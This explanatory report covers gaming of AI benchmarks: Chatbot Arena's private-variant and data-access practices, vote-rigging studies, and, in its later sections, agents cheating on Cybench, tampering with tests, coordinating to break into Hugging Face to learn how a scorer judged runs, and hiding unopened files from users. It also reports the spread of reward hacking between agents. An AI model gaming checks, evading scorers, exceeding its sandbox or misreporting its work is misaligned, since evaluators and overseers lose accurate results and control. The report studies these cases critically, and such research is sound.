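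Developers can test unreleased models on Arena under code names, and the best-known finding of Singh and colleagues is about this practice. They collected about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta, all from the run-up to Llama 4, and ten to Google, and found none from academic laboratories. Another 16 Meta variants were on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that handle images. These counts are approximate because a model can misidentify its maker. The three months also included a major Meta launch, which probably makes Meta look more unusual than it was.

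Developers saw the results privately and could release whichever variant they liked best. The top scorer among ten equally good variants will score, on average, about 1.54 standard errors too high, by the formula given earlier.

Singh and colleagues also report figures that can be used to estimate this effect in points. They entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model without telling Arena. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, each with a margin of about 21 points either way, and four other models ranked between them. If those are the usual 95% margins, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of ten identical copies would score about 17 points too high on average. People take leads of that size seriously, and Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, point to public discussion of differences of only 5 to 20 points.

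Arena replied that the two copies' margins of error overlap, so the test gives no evidence of a substantial difference between them. That is correct, as expected for identical models, but it does not answer the objection, because a developer who picks the higher score benefits from the random difference between the scores.

Real variants differ, so the developer gains more than with identical copies, but less of the gain is false. If σ is the standard error and τ is the standard deviation of the variants' true scores, the best of ten will score about 1.54 × √(σ² + τ²) above the average variant. With σ at 11 points and τ at 20, that is 35 points. On average, about 27 of them reflect a variant that voters prefer, and the other eight are luck. When Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger Cohere model, the versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

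Their simulation is harder to interpret because they report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. By the formula, the first gain requires the variants' scores to have a standard deviation of 65 points, counting both true and random differences, while the second requires only 27, so the two gains cannot come from the same set of variants. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily. The objection is sound, because the spread determines the size of the gain for a given number of variants.

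Arena itself estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes come in. Luck alone would produce a similar gain. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error is about six points, so the best of 50 identical variants would score about 14 points too high. Arena was therefore estimating the error in the published score, whereas Singh and colleagues estimated how much a developer gains from having a choice of variants.

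Arena regards the second kind of gain as a benefit, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is reasonable if every developer has the same chance to test several variants and choose one. If only some do, a company whose models are weaker on average can overtake a rival that enters just one variant. The chosen variant is also the one Arena's voters like most, which may not be the best in other respects.

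Arena said that any developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that its rules had been public since March 2024. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, counting image models, which was two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. This weakens the charge that Arena deliberately favoured some developers. But in the same reply Arena promised to state explicitly in future that developers could test multiple variants, so a small laboratory that had read the earlier rules might well not have known that this was allowed.

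### Who learns what users ask

Private variants also give a developer data if it runs them on its own servers, because it then receives every question that Arena users ask them. Singh and colleagues report that going from one variant to three raised the share of prompts they collected from 5.9% to 19.4%.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) received 29.7% combined. Part of the difference came from how often Arena showed each model. On its busiest day, a model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, while the maximum for Reka, a start-up, was 3.3%.

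Arena said it showed the best models more often to give users a better experience. It also complained that the paper had undercounted open models, and put their share at 40.9%. The published paper's figures for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%, so little of that dispute remains. The remaining disagreement is about fairness, since 124 open models shared that 38.6% of the data while OpenAI alone had about a fifth of the total.

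Such data is useful partly because users repeat prompts. Of the prompts that Singh and colleagues received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To see how much a developer could gain from the data, they trained three copies of a small Cohere model in the same way, except that Arena data made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. They then compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users, and had GPT-4o choose the better answer to each question.

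| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% is the 112% relative gain mentioned earlier, while scores on MMLU fell slightly.

Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions with no human voters, so the result does not show that anyone could gain 112% on Arena itself. Singh and colleagues rely on a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard results and Arena rankings. That correlation may not hold for a model trained on Arena data, because it could learn to give answers that GPT-4o rates higher than people do. The experiment is good evidence that training on Arena data helps a model with Arena's questions, but the gain in live votes is unknown.

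There is some evidence that developers have used the data this way. Bansal and Maini write that recent models such as Google's Gemma were trained on conversations from Arena to raise their scores there.

### Models that quietly disappear

Arena's public code listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models they studied had almost stopped appearing in battles, mostly without notice. This had happened to 87.8% of open-weight models, 89% of fully open-source ones and 80% of proprietary ones. The gap between open and proprietary models is modest, and some of it may reflect which models were old or weak.

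Retiring models from a leaderboard can distort scores even when it's done evenly, because the mix of prompts changes over time. Russian prompts grew from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that was unusually good at Russian but retired in 2023 would have had little chance to benefit from that growth, and its old results would still affect the scores of the models it was compared with.

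Singh and colleagues simulated 2,000 battles between four models, with the main type of task changing halfway through. Retiring one model at that point changed the final ranking of all four. They chose win probabilities that made the models' relative strengths differ sharply between tasks (one model beat another 90% of the time on the first task and 20% on the second). The simulation shows that retiring models can scramble a ranking, but it doesn't estimate how much this had happened on Arena. In its reply, Arena agreed to mark retired models clearly.

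### Dishonest votes

Everything described so far can happen even when all the voters are sincere. Vote rigging requires someone to vote for a chosen model regardless of its answers, and the main obstacle is that the answers are anonymous. Bettors, as well as developers, have a motive to rig votes. Polymarket Explorer's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* lists a betting market that pays out according to Arena's 2026 scores, with a volume of $89,000 from 378 traders.

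Huang and colleagues showed that the anonymity was weak, because they could tell with more than 95% accuracy whether an answer came from a particular model. Using an offline copy of the leaderboard, they estimated that it would take 696 dishonest votes to lift the second-placed model to first, and 3,127 to lift the fifth-placed model to first. However, a voter has to wait for the right model to come up, so casting those 696 votes would take about 45,000 battles.

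Min and colleagues found a form of rigging that needs far fewer battles because it also uses those without the favoured model. In simulations based on about 1.7 million real votes for 129 models, hundreds of new votes were enough to improve a model's rank. Min and colleagues count every battle as a vote, so their result should be compared with the tens of thousands of battles needed by the earlier method, not with the figure of 696. In one demonstration, rigging lifted Microsoft's Phi-3-small by 15 places, while about 27,000 ordinary votes moved it up by one.

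In the newest study, *Leaderboard Hacking* (November 2026), Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues added up to 10,000 votes to a set of about 100,000 public Arena votes on 55 models. Strategic voting moved models up by as many as 20 places, and 23 of the 55 rose by more than ten. A rise of two or three places typically took fewer than 2,000 extra votes.

Two of their methods need no insincere votes. One floods the leaderboard with questions on which the favoured model is strong. The other enters additional models whose results hurt its rivals. Each method raised some models by up to 15 places, and the two together raised one by 45. A filter for unusual voters would have trouble detecting either method, because each vote is an honest judgement of the two answers.

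Fleisig and colleagues trace these weaknesses to the Borda count, an election method in which a candidate earns points for every rival a voter ranks below it. Bradley-Terry scoring in effect produces the same ranking. Election scholars have long known that a candidate's supporters can exploit the Borda count by misreporting their views of other candidates or nominating extra ones. Researchers have documented both tactics in Kiribati, which uses the Borda count in some elections.

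These simulations probably make rigging look easier than it would be on Arena's main leaderboard. Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of votes required is roughly proportional to the size of the leaderboard. The text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, so the 2% that moved a model up two or three places in their data would be about 100,000 votes there. Smaller leaderboards, such as those for coding and search, are closer in size to the one they simulated. Their main results also assume that the voter knows which models are answering. For ethical reasons, they did not test rigging on the live site.

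None of the three studies shows that anybody has rigged Arena. The organisers said in a note in the paper by Huang and colleagues that they knew of no attempts. That is weak reassurance because a successful attempt might go unnoticed, but the simulations are not evidence that one took place. Huang and colleagues had warned the organisers in August 2024 and worked with them on defences. Arena already had bot protection and limits on how fast people could vote, and it was adding logins and further checks for bots.

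A small number of votes can change a ranking even when nobody is cheating. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that on most platforms, removing less than 0.3% of the ratings is enough to change which model is first. The researchers looked for the most influential ratings, so removing the same number at random would usually have much less effect. They found the same weakness in NBA rankings, where removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team. The weakness appears when the leaders are nearly tied, and first place is then weak evidence of which model is better.

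### Arena's rules in late 2026

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations, and Arena has fully adopted one. The right-hand column below is based on Arena's policy page, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. The page is undated, but it covers the site's agent mode, whose leaderboard opened in June 2026.

| Recommendation in 2025 | Arena's rule in late 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Publish every score, including those of private variants, and let nobody withdraw one | Applies to public models only. Developers can withdraw unreleased models, and Arena gives them the results privately. |
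| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit. Developers may test several variants if Arena has the capacity. |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | No quotas. Possible reasons include a newer model in the same series, or cheaper and better rivals. |
| Choose the pairings that reduce uncertainty fastest | Public models usually have an equal chance of selection, with adjustments for leaderboard integrity and user experience. |
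| Say which models Arena has removed | Adopted. A public list records every model retired from battles. |

A company could therefore still test 27 variants before a launch without readers of the leaderboard learning how many it had tried. However, if Arena tested a model anonymously before release, it now labels the model's score "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. In its 2025 reply, Arena had planned to require 2,000 new votes, but only when a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The final rule covers all models tested anonymously before release but doesn't specify how many new votes are enough.

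New votes gradually remove the part of a selected model's score that came from luck. Suppose a model was the best of ten identical variants, and its score after 1,000 votes is 17 points too high. If Arena counts old and new votes together, another 2,000 votes will cut the error to about six points. But a variant that won because voters prefer its style will keep its lead.

Arena's rules now address what Meta did. Arena lists only models that are publicly available or soon will be. A developer that wants a score published before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can be retested.

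Arena has also changed how it cleans and weights votes, according to its changelog. Since July 2025 it has limited how many votes it keeps on the most common prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes and should reduce the benefit of training on repeated questions. It also discards conversations in which a user tries to make a model reveal its identity, and since September 2025 it has excluded users with statistically abnormal voting patterns. Arena says the last filter is meant to remove arbitrary votes, so the filter does not imply that Arena has caught anyone rigging votes.

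Another change from July 2025 gives less weight to battles between models that appear often. Arena says this keeps scores unbiased regardless of how often it shows each model. The correction can balance the number of votes, but it cannot account for how a retired model would have done on questions users began asking after it left.

Unequal access to data has changed least. LMArena's earlier rules, the *Chatbot Arena Policy*, let a developer receive up to 20% of the votes on its unreleased model. Under the current rules, Arena shares conversation data from such tests to help developers improve their models, with no stated upper limit. A company that tests more variants can still expect to see more of what voters ask.

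## What happens when an AI system games its own test?

Most tests of agents, models that use tools to work through a task in many steps, check only the end result. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a common cybersecurity test, the agent has to break into a practice system and bring back a "flag", a string of characters hidden inside. A program then checks whether the string is correct, so an agent can also pass by finding the flag in a write-up published after the original competition.

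An AI system can learn to game its test without any developer intending it. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward, including shortcuts. Researchers call the result reward hacking. A multiple-choice exam leaves little room for it because the model can only pick an answer, but an agent with tools may be able to reach the answer key or even the scoring program.

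*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) cites an agent that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built to demonstrate benchmark gaming. The agent scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified by making every test report success. The paper also cites a finding by Datacurve, which makes the DeepSWE benchmark, that 18–25% of Claude Opus's passes on SWE-bench Pro came from exploiting the project's version history, which nobody had built Claude to do.

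### Passing a task without solving it

Kouremetis and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode ran 22 models from seven developers on 23 tasks of medium difficulty from Cybench, a collection of capture-the-flag exercises. Each model attempted every task under three sets of instructions. The baseline had no rule about cheating. The standard version told the model to solve the task legitimately and not to look for the flag or a solution online or in the test's own files. The severe version listed forbidden actions and warned that any of them meant automatic failure.

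This produced 1,518 runs. A language model read the record of each run, a program searched the records for suspicious commands and queries, and a person settled the remaining disagreements. The results below leave out 23 runs by a model that mostly stopped without trying.

| Instructions | Runs with a cheating attempt | Runs passed | Runs passed without cheating | Share of passes with cheating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
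| Baseline | 33.0% | 41.5% | 26.1% | 37.1% |
| Standard | 18.6% | 42.2% | 36.0% | 14.7% |
| Severe | 8.5% | 36.6% | 34.4% | 5.9% |

Under the baseline, 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once. The exception, an older DeepSeek model, did not pass a single task.

"Cheating" is a harsh word for much of the baseline behaviour. Of the 167 runs with an attempt, 161 involved a web search, which no rule forbade, and a security professional might also look for a published solution online. A pass obtained this way is still misleading, because the exercise is supposed to measure whether the agent can find the weakness itself. The standard and severe rows are better evidence of rule-breaking. In seven severe runs, the rule appeared in the model's written reasoning before the model broke it.

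Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole 15-point gap between the baseline's 41.5% and 26.1% to cheating, and report that some scores were inflated up to five times. That probably overstates the inflation, because an agent that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it without cheating. Their worst case was GPT-5.4, which passed ten tasks at baseline but only two cleanly. Under the standard instructions, it solved nine cleanly, and Claude Opus 4.8 went from eight clean passes out of 19 to 20 out of 20.

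A fairer estimate compares the baseline pass rate, 41.5%, with the share of tasks the models solved cleanly under a ban, which was 34.4% with the severe instructions. That puts the inflation at about seven points. This estimate is rough because each model tried each task only once per condition, and Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that chance alone can shift a model's result by about four tasks out of 23. A clean pass also does not prove skill, because the tasks come from 2022–2024 competitions. A model could have memorised a solution in training, and the run's record might not show it.

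The instructions worked unevenly. Opus 4.8 attempted to cheat on 65.2% of tasks under the baseline and on none under the severe version, while Qwen3 Coder Next stayed at 17.4% throughout. Web cheating fell from 161 runs to 25. Runs in which the agent probed the test's infrastructure rose from 15 to 20, though that increase is small enough to be chance. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) includes other results in which reward hacking was more common, 95% against 80%, when a model was asked to use only methods the task's designer probably intended.

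### Why earlier estimates were so much lower

Two earlier audits had made cheating on Cybench look rare. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found it in about 0.3% of logs, and the Meerkat study found it in 16 of 464 successful runs, or 3.4%.

These percentages have different denominators. Meerkat's 3.4% is a share of passes, so it should be compared with 37.1% in the Dreadnode study. The 0.3% is a share of all logs, and the closest Dreadnode figure is either 15.4% (78 cheated passes in 506 baseline runs) or, with failed attempts included, 33.0%. Kouremetis (2026), in a shorter version of *Every Model Cheats*, stresses that Meerkat examined only successful runs, but that cannot explain the difference between 3.4% and 37.1% because neither figure includes failed attempts.

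Most of the gap must therefore come from other differences. Meerkat counted runs that the agent solved by finding a public write-up or overwriting tests. Dreadnode also counted a pass as cheated if the agent had searched for the name of the challenge or competition, even if it found nothing useful. The instructions probably matter too, because other evaluations may have had built-in rules against cheating. Under Dreadnode's severe instructions, 5.9% of passes involved cheating, which is not far from Meerkat's figure.

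A July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is consistent with this. AISI tested five models on cybersecurity tasks with explicit limits, and all five cheated, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). The Chinese-language article *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that the rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. For each of the three models that were also in the Dreadnode study, AISI's rate was between Dreadnode's severe rate and its higher baseline rate.

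Asking an agent what it did is a poor way to find out. Kouremetis and colleagues report that AISI's models acknowledged that their cheating was impermissible less than half the time. Agents can also misreport ordinary work. NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked 12 agents to review collections of files. In two-thirds of runs the agent left some files unopened, and in about four out of five of those runs it did not tell the user.

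### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to attack a program through one specified weakness. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI at first reported that the agents had broken in to steal solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents' main aim was to learn how the scoring program worked.

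Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce a valid flag for any task, so they had little need of stolen answers. But under the instructions, an agent would fail if it used anything other than the specified weakness. Agents inferred from the benchmark's published paper that the scorer would read the record of each run and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. So they looked for ways to make a cheated pass look legitimate, and searched Hugging Face for other runs that might show how the scorer judged them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the flags the agents already had would have passed.

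Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the most common reason agents gave for joining the attack was to learn about the scorer in order to trick or tamper with it. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks, or shared computing resources and login details. These reasons come from what the agents wrote, which may not fully explain their behaviour. The most common reason does fit their earlier behaviour, since large groups of agents were already working on ways to fool the scorer.

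The investigators could not read all of this themselves, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that the reviewing agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were examining. The other 95% or so of the attacking agents ran on an internal model that OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as a research prototype not intended for release. OpenAI had deactivated that model, so the investigators could not test how it would behave under other conditions.

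OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public information. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* argued in a comment on the forum LessWrong that an investigation on such terms should not be called independent.

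Unsolvable tasks probably contributed. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to attack through the specified weakness, and the agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually been given one of these. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from the hardest 22%. In a smaller case at AISI, a configuration error had made a task impossible, and the model kept trying until it ran code that contacted outside internet services and set off a security alert.

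The incident can't show how often agents cheat, because the investigators' transcripts came mostly from agents that had used the message board. But it raises the question of whether agents learn to cheat from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this question, with 20,111 agents. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammates' work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, as did 34% of those that saw a cheat an AI reviewer had rejected. A test that runs agents separately could therefore greatly underestimate how often they cheat when they can see each other's work.

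### Do the newest models cheat less?

In early December 2026, news sites reported that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less than other companies' agents. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of safety test results from the AI security company Gray Swan. Its Reward Hacking benchmark covers 20 models and gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios of ordinary work. The figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash below are from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), and the rest are from the tracker's front page.

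| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These numbers compare models with their rivals and do not show that cheating has fallen over time. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% is not comparable with the 56.5% that Dreadnode measured for GPT-5.4, because Gray Swan used different tasks and a different definition of cheating. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a large file that another team was still using. That is bad behaviour, but it has little to do with looking up the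 answer to a test.

How often models reward-hack can depend heavily on the tasks they are given. Kouremetis and colleagues cite 2025 results from METR in which models reward-hacked in 0.7% of runs on a general set of tasks and in more than 30% of runs on research engineering tasks.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned actions, such as getting around controls, in realistic browsing and office settings. The LessWrong post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that the largest reductions were in areas close to the Hugging Face incident, while misbehaviour remained comparable in more realistic environments. If so, OpenAI may have corrected the publicised failure more thoroughly than the general tendency. Developers can also train towards tests for cheating, as they can with other benchmarks,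 though Gray Swan makes this harder by keeping its test items private.

### A faulty test or a misbehaving model?

Researchers disagree on how to classify this conduct. Kouremetis and colleagues call it benchmark gaming and expect inflated scores wherever an agent can reach the answers. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) attributes the problem to the models, which seem misaligned with users' goals because they disavow cheating when asked about it and cheat anyway. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the Hugging Face investigators calls the incident a major warning shot. AISI holds that cheating does not necessarily imply a human-like intention to deceive and that it depends largely on how developers train a model.

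How often a model cheats depends on both the model and the test. On Gray Swan's benchmark, models given the same scenarios cheated in 0.8% to 62.8% of runs, so the models themselves must differ. But a model's tendency to cheat can also change with the setup. Opus 4.8 went from the highest rate in the Dreadnode study to zero when only the instructions changed.

Looking up a solution is benchmark gaming, and tampering with the scorer is evaluation manipulation, regardless of intent. The dispute over classification matters mainly for deciding who should have prevented the problem. The test's makers are responsible for unsolvable tasks, and some LessWrong commenters want ExploitGym retired because it contains such tasks. Whoever runs the test is responsible for containing the agents. The developer is responsible for the training, which also shapes how the agent behaves in ordinary work. OpenAI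 both developed the agents and ran the test in July, and the impossible tasks do not excuse a break-in at another company.

Anyone who publishes a score has a duty to check whether the passes were real. AISI says people review its runs before it publishes results. Kouremetis and colleagues studied reports from seven developers and found that four evaluated cybersecurity abilities, but none of the four reported checking those results for cheating. Anthropic called Cybench "saturated" without checking for cheating after Claude Opus 4.6 passed nearly every task. In its report on the next model, Opus 4.7, it excluded cheated runs from the software engineering scores but did not apply the same check to cybersecurity. As with contamination, a developer that misses a cheat has made an honest error, but one that notices it and still publishes the raw pass rate without a warning is gaming the benchmark.

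## How many researchers see a problem?

As of early December 2026, no large survey appears to have asked AI researchers directly about deliberate benchmark gaming. The two closest surveys asked whether their field concentrates too much on benchmarks and whether poor evaluation holds research back, and large majorities said yes. A researcher could say yes to either question without believing that anyone games benchmarks deliberately. Interviews with 24 people in two other studies and a review of published criticism give some idea of what respondents had in mind. Another study, of only eight researchers, compares subfields.

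### NLP researchers in 2022

In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2023) surveyed NLP researchers on 32 opinionated statements in May and June 2022. The survey targeted people who had recently co-authored at least two papers in the venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional society. Of the 480 people who completed it, 327 met that condition, about 5% of the 6,323 who qualified.

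Among survey respondents who took a side, 88% agreed with the statement "Currently, the field focuses too much on optimizing performance on benchmarks." The share of all respondents who agreed was lower, because the 88% leaves out anyone who called the statement ill-posed, felt too poorly informed or preferred not to answer. It was still above 70%, since fewer than 20% of respondents gave one of those answers on any statement. Some of those who agreed may not have felt strongly, because the survey had no neutral option and respondents with even a slight leaning were instructed to choose a side.

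The sample was not random. US residents were overrepresented, at 58% of respondents but 35% of ACL members, and Asia-Pacific residents were underrepresented, at 8% of respondents but 26% of members. About three-quarters of respondents followed or posted about NLP on Twitter, where the researchers had advertised the survey. A better mix of countries would probably not have overturned the result, since no demographic trait had a correlation stronger than 0.25 with any answer. It is harder to rule out that critics of the field were more willing to take part. Respondents' views of the field were mixed, however, with two-thirds saying that most NLP research was of dubious scientific value but 89% saying that NLP had been good for the world.

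Respondents could agree that the field focuses too much on benchmarks without suspecting anyone of cheating. Some might have been thinking of colleagues who spend months honestly making small gains on unimportant tests, while others might have suspected rivals of training on the test questions. The answers therefore give a loose upper limit on the share who were worried about gaming, but no lower limit.

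In the same survey, Michael and colleagues asked whether text-only benchmarks could, even in principle, measure how well a model understands language. Only 36% of those who took a side agreed that they could. These doubts are about construct validity and would remain even if nobody gamed the benchmarks.

### What respondents thought their colleagues believed

Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to predict how many people in the target group would agree with each statement. For the statement about benchmarks, the average prediction was 65%, which was 23 points too low.

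The method probably explains part of that gap. Respondents chose one of five bands, such as 60–80%, and the researchers counted each choice as the midpoint of its band. People who are unsure tend to choose a middle band, which pulls the average towards 50%. Michael and colleagues raise this possibility, and their other results allow a rough check. The table lists every statement that more than 80% of respondents agreed with.

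| Statement, in brief | Agreed | Predicted | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NLP has been good for the world | 89% | 73% | 16 |
| Too much focus on benchmarks | 88% | 65% | 23 |
| NLP will be good for the world | 87% | 71% | 16 |
| Industry will produce the most-cited research | 86% | 64% | 22 |
| NLP should draw more on other disciplines | 82% | 53% | 29 |

Respondents underestimated all five, and the gap for benchmarks is in the middle of the range. Their predictions were much more accurate on questions that actually split the field. For example, they predicted that 49% would agree that a model trained only on text could understand language, and 51% did.

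The survey is therefore good evidence that discontent with benchmarks was more common than NLP researchers realised, but much weaker evidence that they were hiding their doubts about benchmarks in particular. Researchers may have underestimated this discontent partly because they see their colleagues' papers, which are full of benchmark results, more often than they hear their private opinions.

The answers may also overstate private opinion. Michael and colleagues suggest reading them as something between sincere belief and signalling, because respondents can agree with a statement to show that they oppose received wisdom.

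The survey predates ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and the arena leaderboard that opened the following year. Respondents can't have been thinking of companies testing dozens of private variants, or of agents breaking into other systems to learn how a test was scored. They might have become more discontented since, or might now object to different things, but we can't tell from the 88% figure.

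### The wider AI community in 2025

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed its community for a panel report on the future of AI research, published in March 2025. Of the 475 respondents, about 20% were students, and 67% gave a university as their main affiliation, compared with 19% for corporate research. Among those who answered the question on evaluation, 75% agreed or strongly agreed with the statement "The lack of rigor in evaluating AI systems ..." 8% disagreed or strongly disagreed, and 17% did neither.

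The 88% in the NLP survey leaves out people who did not take a side. Calculated the same way, agreement in the AAAI survey rises to 75 out of 83, or 90%. Few people in either sample were willing to defend the way their field evaluates models. But the two surveys asked about different statements, so the similar percentages do not show that opinion stayed the same between 2022 and 2025.

Both figures may be somewhat too high because of how the questions were worded. The AAAI statement presupposes a lack of rigour and covers only its effect, and people often agree with statements put to them. Michael and colleagues considered giving some respondents a negated version of each statement, which would have helped measure this tendency, but decided it would complicate the analysis too much.

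AAAI does not report how many of the 475 respondents answered the question about rigour. Slightly over 55% chose to answer its questions on AI reasoning. If about as many answered the evaluation questions, the 75% figure comes from around 260 people, who may have chosen the topic because it already bothered them. But they had first-hand experience of evaluation, as 90% spent more than 10% of their working time on it and 30% spent more than 30%.

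Respondents could agree that there is a "lack of rigour" without suspecting anyone of gaming, because honest error is enough to justify the complaint. Bean and colleagues, for example, found that benchmark papers rarely use statistical tests, and a respondent who knew this could agree for that reason alone.

In a follow-up question, AAAI asked for the biggest challenge in evaluating AI systems, and 40% chose a lack of suitable methods, 26% the difficulty of seeing inside the systems, and 18% the cost and time involved. That leaves 16% for all other answers, so at most about one respondent in six can have named gaming or contamination, whether or not it was on the list. Others may have had it in mind when they chose "lack of suitable methods", since a leaked test is in a sense unsuitable. The panel members' chapter on evaluation mentions contamination and Goodhart's law, but that is the opinion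 of a few senior researchers, not a survey result.

Fewer respondents (58%) thought organisations would hesitate to deploy AI systems without more compelling evaluation methods. AAAI takes the gap between this figure and the 75% as a sign of concern that organisations are rushing AI into use without proper assessment. Respondents may instead have expected organisations to rely on their own tests, as interviews with people who choose and build AI products suggest many do.

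### How people read the scores

For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States in September 2024. Eight worked in research, eight in or around product development (including a nurse and a venture capitalist) and three in policy. All of them used benchmarks to compare models, but few treated a score as an absolute measure of a model's abilities. One engineer compared a score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but not for comparing two people's health.

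The groups differed in what they would use a better score for. In research, a better score was enough to count as progress. The leader of one AI team said that an academic paper that does not beat the benchmark will not get published. People in product development wanted more than that. A software developer had never seen anyone launch a product, or decide against it, because of a benchmark. A research scientist got "very nervous" when colleagues treated a benchmark result as proof that a model was ready. Policy work has a further difficulty, because a regulator can know that one model is more capable than another without knowing whether either is dangerous.

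Low scores carried more weight than high ones. A sharp fall could send a team back to look for a mistake, and a research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" that could end a project. So practitioners who distrusted benchmarks still responded to them. Hardy and colleagues sorted passages from the transcripts by theme and found ten in which a benchmark result directly determined a decision, 14 in which it influenced one and only two in which it had no influence. These are counts of passages, not people, but they suggest that practitioners do not ignore benchmarks.

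Hardy and colleagues also report that academics generally considered public benchmarks suitable for measuring research progress. This is compatible with the NLP survey, in which 88% saw too much focus on benchmarks, because a measure can be useful and still get too much attention. One PhD student said that the job would be impossible without benchmarks, and also that the goal in academia is "to just push the number higher". Only eight interviewees came from research, which is too few to estimate how many academics hold both views.

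Hardy and colleagues did not ask specifically about gaming, but they did ask about the risks of relying on benchmarks and about people's biggest complaints, so anyone worried about gaming could have raised it. None of the 85 themes they used to sort the answers is specifically about gaming or contamination. The main complaint was that benchmarks test something other than what users need. For instance, a researcher working on medical AI had found that multiple-choice questions were a poor guide to how models perform in a clinic, which would be equally true if the scores were honest.

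Hardy and colleagues call contamination a frequently voiced concern but don't say how many people raised it. An AI engineer described keeping test data private and making sure that model providers would neither store it nor train on it. That precaution takes effort, so it is better evidence of real concern than a survey response. The venture capitalist said that public benchmarking had become "like propaganda", which is closer to an accusation of bad faith, but this was one investor's remark and did not describe any particular practice.

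Hardy and colleagues recruited participants through professional contacts, social media and referrals from earlier participants. Sixteen of the 19 were men, and only a small minority had decided against using benchmarks. The participants' answers help identify what kinds of doubt exist, but turning them into percentages would be a mistake.

### Builders of safety tests

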